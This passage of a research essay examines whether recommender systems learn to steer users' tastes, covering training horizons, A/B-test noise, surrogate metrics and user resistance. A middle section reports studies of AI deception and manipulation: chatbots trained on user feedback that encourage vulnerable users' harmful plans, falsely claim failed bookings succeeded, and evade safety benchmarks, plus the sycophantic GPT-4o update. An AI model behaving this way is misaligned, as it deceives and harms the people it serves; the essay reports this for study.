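| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long horizon raised engagement 31 percent by moving users far from their original tastes and concentrating them in one region. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes. Under random recommendations, most users would have drifted towards the other region.

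The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but much less. So myopia reduced steering in this simulation without preventing it.

However, the researchers built the link between predictability and engagement into their simulated users, who also have to pick something at every step. They say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning can find and exploit Russell's mechanism where it exists, but we need other evidence to tell whether it exists on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

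### What deployed recommenders get credit for

Long-horizon training was already spreading when that paper appeared. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a growing trend and cite work by YouTube, Meta and others. Their references include Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook described publicly in 2018 and used for notifications. Flodorner had raised this kind of system in reply to Freitas-Groff, but wondered whether a myopic algorithm would have done just as well.

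*RecoMind* (2025) reports a more recent experiment that made that comparison on 40 million users of a video streaming platform. It tested a greedy policy, with a one-step horizon, against a reinforcement learning policy trained to maximise value over a whole session. The reinforcement learning policy increased the number of watches by 8.85 percent, so a platform can benefit a lot from a longer horizon. But a session is a short time in which to change someone's tastes, and the gain could have come from putting videos in a better order.

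Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to increase the long-run value of the relationship between each viewer and each video maker. In late 2024 the company tested it on 20 percent of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent, and weekly retention, the rate at which people come back, rose by 0.021 percent. These changes were tiny for the average user, but the paper calls even a 0.02 percent gain in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's scale, because it represents millions of additional active users.

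A platform can also lengthen the horizon without reinforcement learning, by training an ordinary predictor to forecast later behavior. Pinterest, where users save images called Pins, has trained a model to forecast whether people would return to their saved Pins on the same day or within seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. The model is still fitted to logs, but the logs now include results from days after the recommendation. The claim that a model fitted to logs gets no credit for later effects is therefore true only if the logs stop at the next click.

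A system that uses reinforcement learning may also have a short horizon. Kuaishou's OneRec uses reinforcement learning to fit recommendations to users' preferences, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of user activity as the main results of its live test. Comparing versions by a seven-day measure brings a longer horizon into the choice of which version to keep, whatever the training reward covers.

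None of these tests separated steering people's preferences from learning them. A recommender that is rewarded when people return may succeed by finding out what they already wanted to return to. The platforms also reward recommenders when people watch, save and return, not when people become more predictable. The tests are evidence that training horizons are no longer always short, but not that longer horizons have made anyone easier to predict.

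### Why retention is hard to train on

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest explain why platforms still find long horizons difficult. Whether someone returns is a rare, noisy signal that arrives late, and it is hard to tell which of many earlier recommendations led them to return. Reinforcement learning could in principle deal with this, but it needs a lot of data and has to choose among an enormous number of items.

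They therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent became active in this sense. Given one person who became active and one who did not, their model would rank the first higher 65 to 70 percent of the time.

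The best signals were saving Pins, moving from one Pin to related ones, and engaging deeply with varied content. Pinterest then began crediting recommendations for saves, downloads and screenshots that come later in the same session, with less weight on those that come much later. Wang and colleagues report that this increased engagement and retention in live tests. Pinterest has deployed the method on its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications.

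The training signal covers only a session, but people chose it because it predicts what users will do over the following weeks. That choice could still introduce an incentive that works too slowly for the model to learn from a single session. For example, if a certain kind of session tended to change people's habits and bring them back more often, a search for predictive signals would favour it even if nobody knew why it worked. Wang and colleagues say that their evidence on session length and return is observational, not causal, so they may also be rewarding behaviour that merely accompanies a person's decision to use Pinterest more.

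The signals they found also count against the idea that a longer horizon must narrow people's tastes. People who engaged deeply with varied content returned more often, although those who browsed lightly across many categories returned less often once the researchers controlled for how much people had seen. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that short-term training makes what people see more uniform and discourages them from returning. Someone who explores several subjects in depth may be harder to predict than someone who looks at only one, so training for retention on Pinterest could make people less predictable.

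### How far ahead must a system look?

How long a horizon has to be depends on how quickly people change. In the earlier invented example, a user's click rate falls from 10 to 8 percent while a platform spends a hundred recommendations changing her tastes, and then rises to 11 percent. A learner that counts all later clicks in full should accept the early loss.

Now suppose that each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, as in the long-horizon recommender of Carroll and colleagues. The early loss is then worth 1.27 clicks and the later gains total only 0.37, so the learner does better by leaving her tastes alone. If each step counts only 0.1 percent less, the loss is worth 1.90 clicks and the gains 9.05. Steering becomes worthwhile when the reduction per step falls below about 0.4 percent. A system can therefore have what engineers would call a long horizon and still discount later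 steps too much to gain from a slow change in taste.

If a single recommendation could produce the same lasting rise in clicks, a much shorter horizon would be enough. Losing 0.02 of a click once to gain 0.01 at every later step produces a net gain even if each step counts for 30 percent less than the one before. Following an account on X takes one click and seems to have lasting effects on what people read. A single-session horizon may be long enough for changes that quick, but a gradual change in someone's tastes could remain out of reach of most of the systems described here.

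## Is the training signal too noisy to teach steering?

Even a system with a long enough horizon can only learn to steer people if the effects of its outputs show up in its data. One recommendation probably changes a person's later behaviour very little, and she may also change jobs, make new friends or get tired of her phone, which adds noise to the data. Freitas-Groff expected the gain from making people more predictable to be much smaller than this noise. He is almost certainly right about a single person's history, but a large platform can average over millions of people. Noise then mainly keeps the system from learning effects that are slow as well as small, and it protects some people much less than others.

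### How many people it takes to detect a small effect

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a widely used rule of thumb for the size of an A/B test:

people in each group ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference between the groups that the company wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the outcome across people. A test of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent and 0.84 to the 80 percent.

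For a click, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the click rate. Suppose a new recommender shifts people's later click rate by 0.1 percentage points, so δ = 0.001. If people click half the time, σ² is 0.25, and the test needs 16 × 0.25/0.001² = 4 million people in each group. If they click 10 percent of the time, σ² is 0.09, and the test needs 1.44 million per group.

No single user's history could reveal such a shift. If each click were independent of the others, detecting it would take about 4 million recommendations from each recommender. A user who saw 100 recommendations a day would need about 110 years with the old recommender and another 110 with the new one.

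Her clicks would also not be independent, so her history is even less informative. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the standard formula gives a required sample of 1,440 sessions, but a formula that allows for the similarity between one person's sessions gives 949 people with nearly 4,000 sessions between them. In one real case, the correction lengthened a test from one week to four.

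The same rule applies to prediction loss. Suppose a platform always forecasts a 10 percent chance of a click. The squared error is 0.81 when someone clicks and 0.01 when she doesn't, so detecting a change in the average error takes the same 1.44 million people as detecting a change in the click rate. If the platform always forecasts 50 percent, the error is 0.25 whether or not people click, so no sample is large enough to show a change.

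Large platforms can reach these numbers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Netflix's recommender with 8.5 million users. Pinterest's test of revisited Pins had about 12 million people in each group.

A company can also learn from tests that are too small to be conclusive. In the 50 percent example, suppose it tests only 400,000 people in each group and keeps whichever recommender did better. It will choose correctly about 81 percent of the time. With 40,000 people in each group, it will still choose correctly 61 percent of the time, and this slight advantage adds up over many tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. The paper came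 out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities.

Each training update moves the model in the direction that the latest data support, even if the support is weak. Over many updates, random errors tend to cancel out while a consistent effect accumulates. Random noise therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, provided that the training method attributes the effect to the output that caused it.

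### What A/B tests select for

When a company keeps whichever version does best in its A/B tests, the tests act as an outer loop and can favour steering even if the model itself is myopic. The kind of steering they favour depends on what the company measures.

Companies mostly measure business results. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists long-term retention, cumulative revenue and customer lifetime value as typical goals. In the standard problem Sigerson and colleagues use, a company wants to know how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily active users six months later. Neither mentions how predictable people become. A version that makes people more predictable therefore has an advantage in these tests only if predictable people also spend more or come back more often.

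Sometimes the opposite seems to be true. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment that made home page recommendations more diverse. More people then watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. In the Netflix experiment, better recommendations increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards a larger number of moderately popular ones. This probably made the audience harder to predict from the totals alone, although individual viewers may have become easier to predict.

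Launch decisions also depend on more than test results. The workshop participants agreed that companies weigh costs and benefits that their main measures leave out. So if managers notice that a version steers people in ways they dislike, they can reject it.

### How Google measured lasting changes in its users

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether the ads people see today change how willing they are to click on ads months later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls a fall in this willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". Both are changes in the users themselves, the kind that Freitas-Groff thought noise would hide.

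An ordinary A/B test can't isolate the lasting effects of ads on people. If one group sees more ads for three months, its clicks differ from the other group's both because there are more ads on the page today and because the earlier ads have changed people. The immediate effect is often so much larger that even a small change in it, caused by the season or another update to the system, can hide the lasting effect. The team found it basically impossible to correct for these changes with statistical models.

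They solved the problem by showing both groups identical pages after the months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. This is essentially the test that Freitas-Groff proposed in 2021, except that Google measured ad clicks instead of predictability.

The drawback was that the team had to wait until the end of the experiment for a result. So each day they also drew a new random set of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, from a large pool that normally saw the standard pages, and gave this set the new treatment for that day only. They compared it with the cookies that had received the new treatment all along. Both sets saw the same kind of page that day but had different histories, so the team could measure how users were changing while the experiment was still running.

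Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The main cause was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. Good ads made people more willing to click on later ones, and bad ads made them less willing.

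Google acted on these studies. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear, ranking ads partly by their long-term effect on users. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They also used their results to build a measure that predicts the long-term effect of a change, and Google used it to judge later experiments. A company can therefore find a lasting effect on its users despite the noise and use it to select new versions.

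However, this selection probably made people less predictable. By showing fewer and better ads, Google made people more willing to click on each one, and when click rates are low, raising them makes clicks harder to predict. A firm that cared only about accurate prediction would have had no reason to reduce ads blindness.

This knowledge is also hard to get. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had very few data points to build its model from. The team measured changes only in whole populations and did not try to identify which individuals had changed. The account is also Google's own, although the team considered whether a peculiarity of long-lived cookies might explain the results, and argued that ad quality would be unlikely to predict such a peculiarity.

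People don't always want fewer ads. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. At the margin, people preferred the version with more advertising. A company's findings from a long experiment on its own users may therefore not apply to another company's ads.

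Google researchers have also proposed training a system directly on this kind of lasting effect. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the ads shown in one round of their model change each user's click rate in the next, and the system uses reinforcement learning to choose ads based on these later effects too. Training would reward such a system for changing people so that they click more, rather than so that they become more predictable.

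### Slow effects and short tests

Most A/B tests are much shorter than Google's studies. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations which found that most experiments in the industry ran for two weeks or less. Workshop participants said that a change in ranking on social media can take around a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

If such an effect grows along the kind of curve that Google found, only about 15 percent of it appears by the end of the first week. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a test based on behaviour on that day needs about 45 times as many people as a test of the full effect. To detect an eventual shift of 0.1 percentage points from a base rate of 10 percent, it would need roughly 65 million people in each group. Few companies have that many users available for one test, so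 the noise objection is strong for changes that take months to develop.

Companies try to get around this by using early behaviour to predict later results. A surrogate index is a formula that combines short-term measures, such as clicks and return visits in the first week, into a forecast of a long-term outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the standard version. First, once we know a user's short-term measures, also knowing whether that user received the change being tested must not improve the forecast. Second, the relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new test as in the old data.

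Slow steering would violate the first assumption. Suppose a recommender gradually gives people a taste for one kind of video without affecting their clicks or visits in the first week. The index would not reflect this change, so a company that relied on the index would have no reason to prefer that recommender. Sigerson and colleagues add that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the test has ended, which also breaks the standard assumptions.

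Surrogates nevertheless seem to work well over a couple of months. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a check of 200 tests at Netflix, in which conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with outcomes after 63 days 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that looked worth launching on the early data, 79 percent still looked worth launching after 63 days. The workshop participants also thought it rare for a change to look good early and turn out bad, or the reverse. But they said that systematic public evidence on this is scarce, and 63 days is short compared with the years people spend using these services.

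The exceptions matter here because several involve attention-grabbing content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual signals for holding back low-quality posts, including clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube found the reverse when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

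In both cases, a company that trusted only the short test would have promoted the content that people eventually tired of, because noise and delay hid the later loss of interest but not the early gain. So noise and delay protect people from steering that benefits a company slowly, but they can also remove the company's reason to stop steering that benefits it immediately.

Noise can also mislead a company. By chance, one group in a test may contain more people who are active anyway, and it will then score higher on both early clicks and later retention. Sigerson and colleagues explain that a team comparing many weak tests can find a strong relationship between the two measures even if it shuffles the groups so that no real effect exists. A company that chooses its surrogate based on this relationship may reward recommenders for something that doesn't bring people back.

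A correlation between two measures may disappear once a company tries to exploit it. One participant described a case in which engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60. A team could raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

Some platforms also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who receive none of the recent changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and uses such a group to measure their cumulative effect. Shifts too small to detect individually may be visible together. The company then knows that its changes have shifted users' behavior, but a single comparison can't show which changes were responsible, so it provides little signal for training.

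### Noise does not protect everyone equally

The figure of 4 million people applies only if we look at nothing but the average effect. Suppose instead that 2 percent of people shift by 5 percentage points and everyone else stays the same. The average shift is still 0.1 points. But if the platform can identify the susceptible people, it can compare them alone and needs only 16 × 0.25/0.05² = 1,600 in each group. A random sample of 80,000 users contains that many, so detecting the same average effect takes a fiftieth of the sample.

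A model can learn to make this distinction without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and those like the badly rated ones less likely.

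In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received a short description of each user, which might suggest that she was gullible or dependent on the therapist, or that she made her own decisions.

Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with almost everyone else. The ratings from the other 98 percent didn't prevent this, because the model could reply differently to different people. The result also held when the gameable users weren't described as gullible.

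In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user and failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

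This is steering, because the model got better ratings by changing what people wanted to do. A third setting shows it more directly. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since the harmful choice always led to a good experience.

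Averages also made the behaviour hard to detect. After training with 2 percent gameable users, the therapy model scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a group of users too small to affect its score on a general test.

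These results count against the idea that a signal from a few people gets lost among the many, but they are much weaker evidence about delay, because the users gave their ratings within one or two turns of the conversation. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. But for now, the failure fits the objection that delayed effects are hard to learn from.

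All the users were simulated, and they probably gave more consistent ratings than real people would. The model learned to get approval. It received no reward for making users predictable, and the researchers did not test whether the users it influenced became easier to predict.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

A similar problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

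The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user ratings can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

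A slight, consistent preference for flattery doesn't average out, even though individual ratings are noisy. People rate answers for many reasons, most of them unrelated to whether the answer was honest. But if they approved of flattering answers 51 percent of the time and frank ones 50 percent of the time, 40,000 ratings of each would be enough to detect the difference. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. With that many users, collecting more ratings can make a model more likely to learn to flatter.

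OpenAI's A/B test before the release could not correct a bias in users' ratings, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. The company tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive results.

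In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. That fits the experiments at Facebook and YouTube, where an early gain in activity hid a later loss. In each case the immediate reaction was easy to measure but misleading about the longer-term effect.

People's attachment to GPT-4o also varied widely. When OpenAI decided to retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) reports that some of them protested passionately, partly because they found its replacement cold. They were attached to GPT-4o in general, not specifically to the version OpenAI had withdrawn. Still, a group that small would barely affect an average over all users, however strongly its members felt.

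Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that flattery made people more predictable. An assistant that agrees with everyone may make their ratings easier to forecast, since more of the ratings will be positive. But people's later actions could become more varied, because the assistant encourages whatever each person already had in mind.

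## Can users resist steering or leave?

People can limit how much a platform steers them by leaving for a rival, acting strategically towards the algorithm, reacting against a prediction they notice, or changing for reasons of their own. But these mostly protect people who notice the influence and have an alternative, and someone who resists isn't necessarily harder to predict.

### What a good alternative is worth

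The model that Hardt and colleagues use to study personalisation, in which people bear a cost to get a favourable decision, also gives a simple theory of leaving. Nobody will pay more than the amount by which the firm's service beats the best alternative. If that advantage is Δγ, then the firm's performative power P, the largest average change it can cause, has a cap:

P ≤ 2LΔγ

Here, L is the furthest that a person can move per unit of cost. L had a different meaning in the earlier ceiling on gains from steering.

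Suppose an exercise app gives a monthly reward worth $20 to users who run at an hour it chooses, while a rival gives $12 with no conditions. The app's advantage is $8. If a user would need $4 to make up for each hour her run is moved from her favourite time, she will accept a shift of two hours at most. L is a quarter of an hour per dollar, so the cap on how far a new rule can move her run is 2 × 0.25 × 8 = 4 hours. This is twice her limit because an earlier rule may already have moved her from her favourite time of 6 pm to 4 pm, and a new one could then move her to 8 pm. The cap would fall to half an hour if the rival raised its reward to $19, and to zero at $20.

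Full personalisation gives a firm as much power as the model allows, because people start with different preferences. If the app rewards only runs at 8 pm, people who prefer to run before 6 pm or after 10 pm will ignore it. A firm that wanted accurate forecasts could instead set a separate hour for each person and predict that she would run then.

The cap assumes that people are rational, know the rule and their own costs, and can switch freely. These assumptions fit a search page badly. When researchers swapped Google's results, people clicked on different links and showed no sign of noticing, so the change presumably cost them almost nothing. L is then very large, and the cap allows a great deal of power even if a rival is nearly as good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also cite work by Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that models like this predict sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't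 match reality. In the example, a user makes the whole change if it costs a cent less than it is worth to her, and no change if it costs a cent more.

The model also measures the burden of a change from a fixed starting point. If the runner comes to like 8 pm after a year, the app can move her again from there. Steering that changes tastes could therefore eventually move someone by much more than four hours.

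### Two rivals with the same service

Hardt and colleagues then model two firms with identical services that compete for the same people. Each firm accepts anyone whose score is above a threshold, and people can raise their scores by spending money or effort. A firm earns money on suitable customers and loses it on unsuitable ones. A firm with a stricter threshold than its rival loses its customers, and a firm whose threshold is too low loses money. At equilibrium, both firms use the lowest threshold that avoids a loss, and both have zero performative power. Similarly, in classical economics, price competition between two sellers of identical goods is enough to remove all profit.

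Even when each firm has zero power, people behave differently than they would without the firms. They still work to reach the threshold that both firms use, but neither firm can move them any further on its own. Something similar could happen with feeds. If every video service trains for watch time and ends up promoting the same kind of video, someone who switches services will find much the same influence.

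Hardt and colleagues also consider a market where many firms share the same objective and people choose among them at random. With ten firms, each has a tenth of a monopolist's power, because its choices reach only a tenth of the people. As the number of firms grows, the equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, perhaps because the same investors own them, their power adds up and they can choose the performatively optimal predictor. Competition therefore removes much of the reason to steer people deliberately, but ordinary retraining can still change people on the way to a stable point.

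### The cost of leaving, and who leaves

Few services are perfect substitutes. Someone who leaves a music service may lose her playlists, and someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends who stay. Suppose the rival exercise app matches the $20 reward, but the runner would lose a training history she values at $8 if she switched. The first app's advantage is $8 again, and the cap returns to four hours. The more useful a platform's knowledge of someone is to her, the more she loses by leaving, so learning about people can also give a platform more room to steer them.

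People do turn away from services that get worse, but it can take a long time, as it did in Facebook's two-year test of a feed with more low-quality posts.

Departures can make a predictor look more accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes "sampling feedback loops", in which decisions based on a model shrink some groups in its later training data, sometimes until they disappear. Suppose a platform's squared error averages 0.09 for 70 percent of its users and 0.25 for the rest, or 0.138 overall. If half of the less predictable group leaves, the average falls to 0.118, although nobody who stayed has become more predictable. A manager watching revenue would probably notice the loss of 15 percent of users, but an outer loop that compared versions only by accuracy would favour the version that had driven them away.

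Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site typically ended up with a single type of user, but a simulation can't show who leaves real platforms. A platform's predictions should become more accurate if repetitive feeds drive out people with broad tastes, but less accurate if a specialist rival attracts people with a single hobby, who are some of the platform's most predictable users.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

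If a navigation service forecasts a jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it empty. A prediction that makes itself less accurate is called self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that influential economic forecasts would necessarily fail because people would act on them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication, as long as the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

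Suppose 80 percent of drivers take a bridge if the forecast is that nobody will, and this share falls by 0.6 percentage points for every point added to the forecast. If the service forecasts 80 percent, only 32 percent take the bridge, but a forecast of 50 percent is exactly right. Ordinary retraining also leads to this forecast. Starting from zero, the forecast moves to 80, 32, 61 and 44 percent, and eventually settles at 50. The drivers react against the forecast throughout, but because they do so in a regular way, the service can still learn to predict how many will take the bridge.

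*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which a firm learns from a sample of people and then releases its model to everyone. Its example is a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and do what it predicts, while drivers in the wider area do the opposite. The model then seems accurate in testing but fails after release.

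A milder, less contrived version doesn't need contrary drivers. If the app sends a few hundred test users down a quiet street, the street stays quiet, as forecast, but if it sends everyone, the street jams.

Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on its sample. The limits get looser as more people in the sample respond to predictions. The researchers illustrate this with German employment records, in which 1,816 of 60,147 job seekers (3 percent) changed at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days of losing their jobs. With 95 percent confidence, the loss on the population was at most about 0.30 higher than on the sample, and these job seekers' changes accounted for 0.29 of that limit. Forecasting 50 percent for everyone would give a total loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so the guarantee is weak even when few people respond.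 The limit covers the worst case, and the actual extra loss could be far smaller.

A firm that changes the people it learns from has more trouble generalising to others, which gives the objection some support. But Rodemann and colleagues also show that a firm can use the changes in its sample over several rounds to estimate how many people in the wider population will respond. Resistance in a test group can therefore help a firm anticipate resistance elsewhere.

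Traffic forecasts are also unusually likely to negate themselves, because drivers compete for space on the road, whereas a video doesn't get slower when more people watch it. Forecasts of watch time tend to fulfil themselves, as in Hardt's model of retraining, so viewers would have to act deliberately to defeat one.

### Training the feed

Many people adjust their behaviour to influence an algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. The songs always came at random from the same pool, so only the instructions differed. Participants who read that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that it gave more weight to listening time. The half of participants who expected personalised recommendations at the end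 rated 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs early and spent less time on each. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

A like or a skip partly reflects what people believe about the algorithm, so a platform that treats it as a direct sign of taste will make mistakes. But much of this behaviour is meant to help the predictor. Some participants gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked because they wanted more rock or punk. In the model behind the 2LΔγ cap, the firm has power because people are willing to change themselves for a better result. Cen and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Haupt and colleagues (2023) in which strategic users exaggerate how they differ from others, which would presumably make different types of user easier to distinguish.

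Other participants tried to mislead the algorithm. One described being "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking videos they disliked and leaving the room while unwanted ones played. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Separate accounts could make people easier to predict, since each may show more uniform tastes than the person has. About 47 percent of participants described acting strategically on real platforms, but this estimate is rough. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

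One person's false clicks mostly spoil her own recommendations, but an organised group can change what a model learns. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which members add an unusual signal to their data and pair it with the outcome they want the model to predict. If 1 percent of users do this with a signal that appears in only 0.1 percent of other people's data, they supply about 91 percent of the data containing it, so the model will mostly learn the association they chose. Researchers have studied such strategies for giving underrepresented musicians more exposure and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) looks at people who engage with posts, or avoid them, to change what others see. These methods can give users real influence, but users have to know what they want to change and, for the planted signal, coordinate.

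### Do "not interested" buttons work?

Platform controls take less effort to use. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts on simulated phones. An account searched for cooking videos and watched 25 of them, then watched every cooking video in its main feed and skipped everything else. Of the next 200 videos in that feed, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything.

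The researchers then copied the viewing history of such an account to new accounts to test different reactions from the same starting point. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it and 4.75 percent for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in an unpersonalised feed. In 10 of 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did.

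The button worked, at least for these accounts. But TikTok puts it behind the share menu or a long press, where many people may never find it. The bots were also more persistent than most people would be, and they had only one interest. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who found the button ineffective, because a statistically significant fall may still be smaller than a user expects.

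The effect could also wear off. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching the topic. Their feeds then showed significantly more of it than the feeds of accounts that kept refusing, in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after using the button. Most people would want their feed to follow a renewed interest in cooking, but for someone trying to stop gambling, a brief lapse can bring the betting videos back.

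To use such a control, a person must also want to see less of something. If a feed has gradually led her to like betting videos, she has no reason to use it. Using it also gives the platform information about her, just as following an account does.

People who feel that a feed reflects them inaccurately often rely on guesses about how it works. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews research on these "folk theories" and on people's irritation when acting on them changes nothing.

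### Reacting against recommendations

Psychologists use the term reactance for the unpleasant urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened (Brehm, 1966). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes reactance as depending on how important the freedom is to someone and how strong she thinks the threat is. An unobtrusive change to a feed should therefore provoke very little reactance.

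People sometimes reject advice from algorithms. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants set prices in a market game with an algorithm that recommended either 1 or 4. When it recommended 1, they set a higher price 32 to 43 percent of the time. The paper suggests that this may reflect algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially when following the advice looks costly. Participants may have been protecting their earnings, so this isn't clear evidence of reactance. They were also responding to advice about what to do, whereas a feed acts on a forecast of what people will do anyway.

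A direct test would show some people a forecast of their own next choice, hide it from others, and compare how often the forecasts were right in each group.

Having some control may also make people less wary of an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm's predictions when they can adjust them. A platform that adds controls may therefore let people refuse some recommendations while making them more inclined to accept the rest.

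*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. When they consume less of what is recommended, they return towards their original tastes. But *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), which studies similar users, cites research finding that online shoppers typically follow recommendations, even random ones. The strategy also requires people to notice that they are drifting, and after years of gradual change they may no longer remember what they used to like.

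A person who steadfastly refuses recommendations is still predictable. If she never clicks on anything labelled "recommended for you", her click rate on those items is zero and a model can forecast it perfectly. Her refusal is a good defence against steering for engagement, because it deprives the platform of clicks. But a platform that optimised only for predictive accuracy would have nothing to gain by winning her back.

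### Changing for one's own reasons

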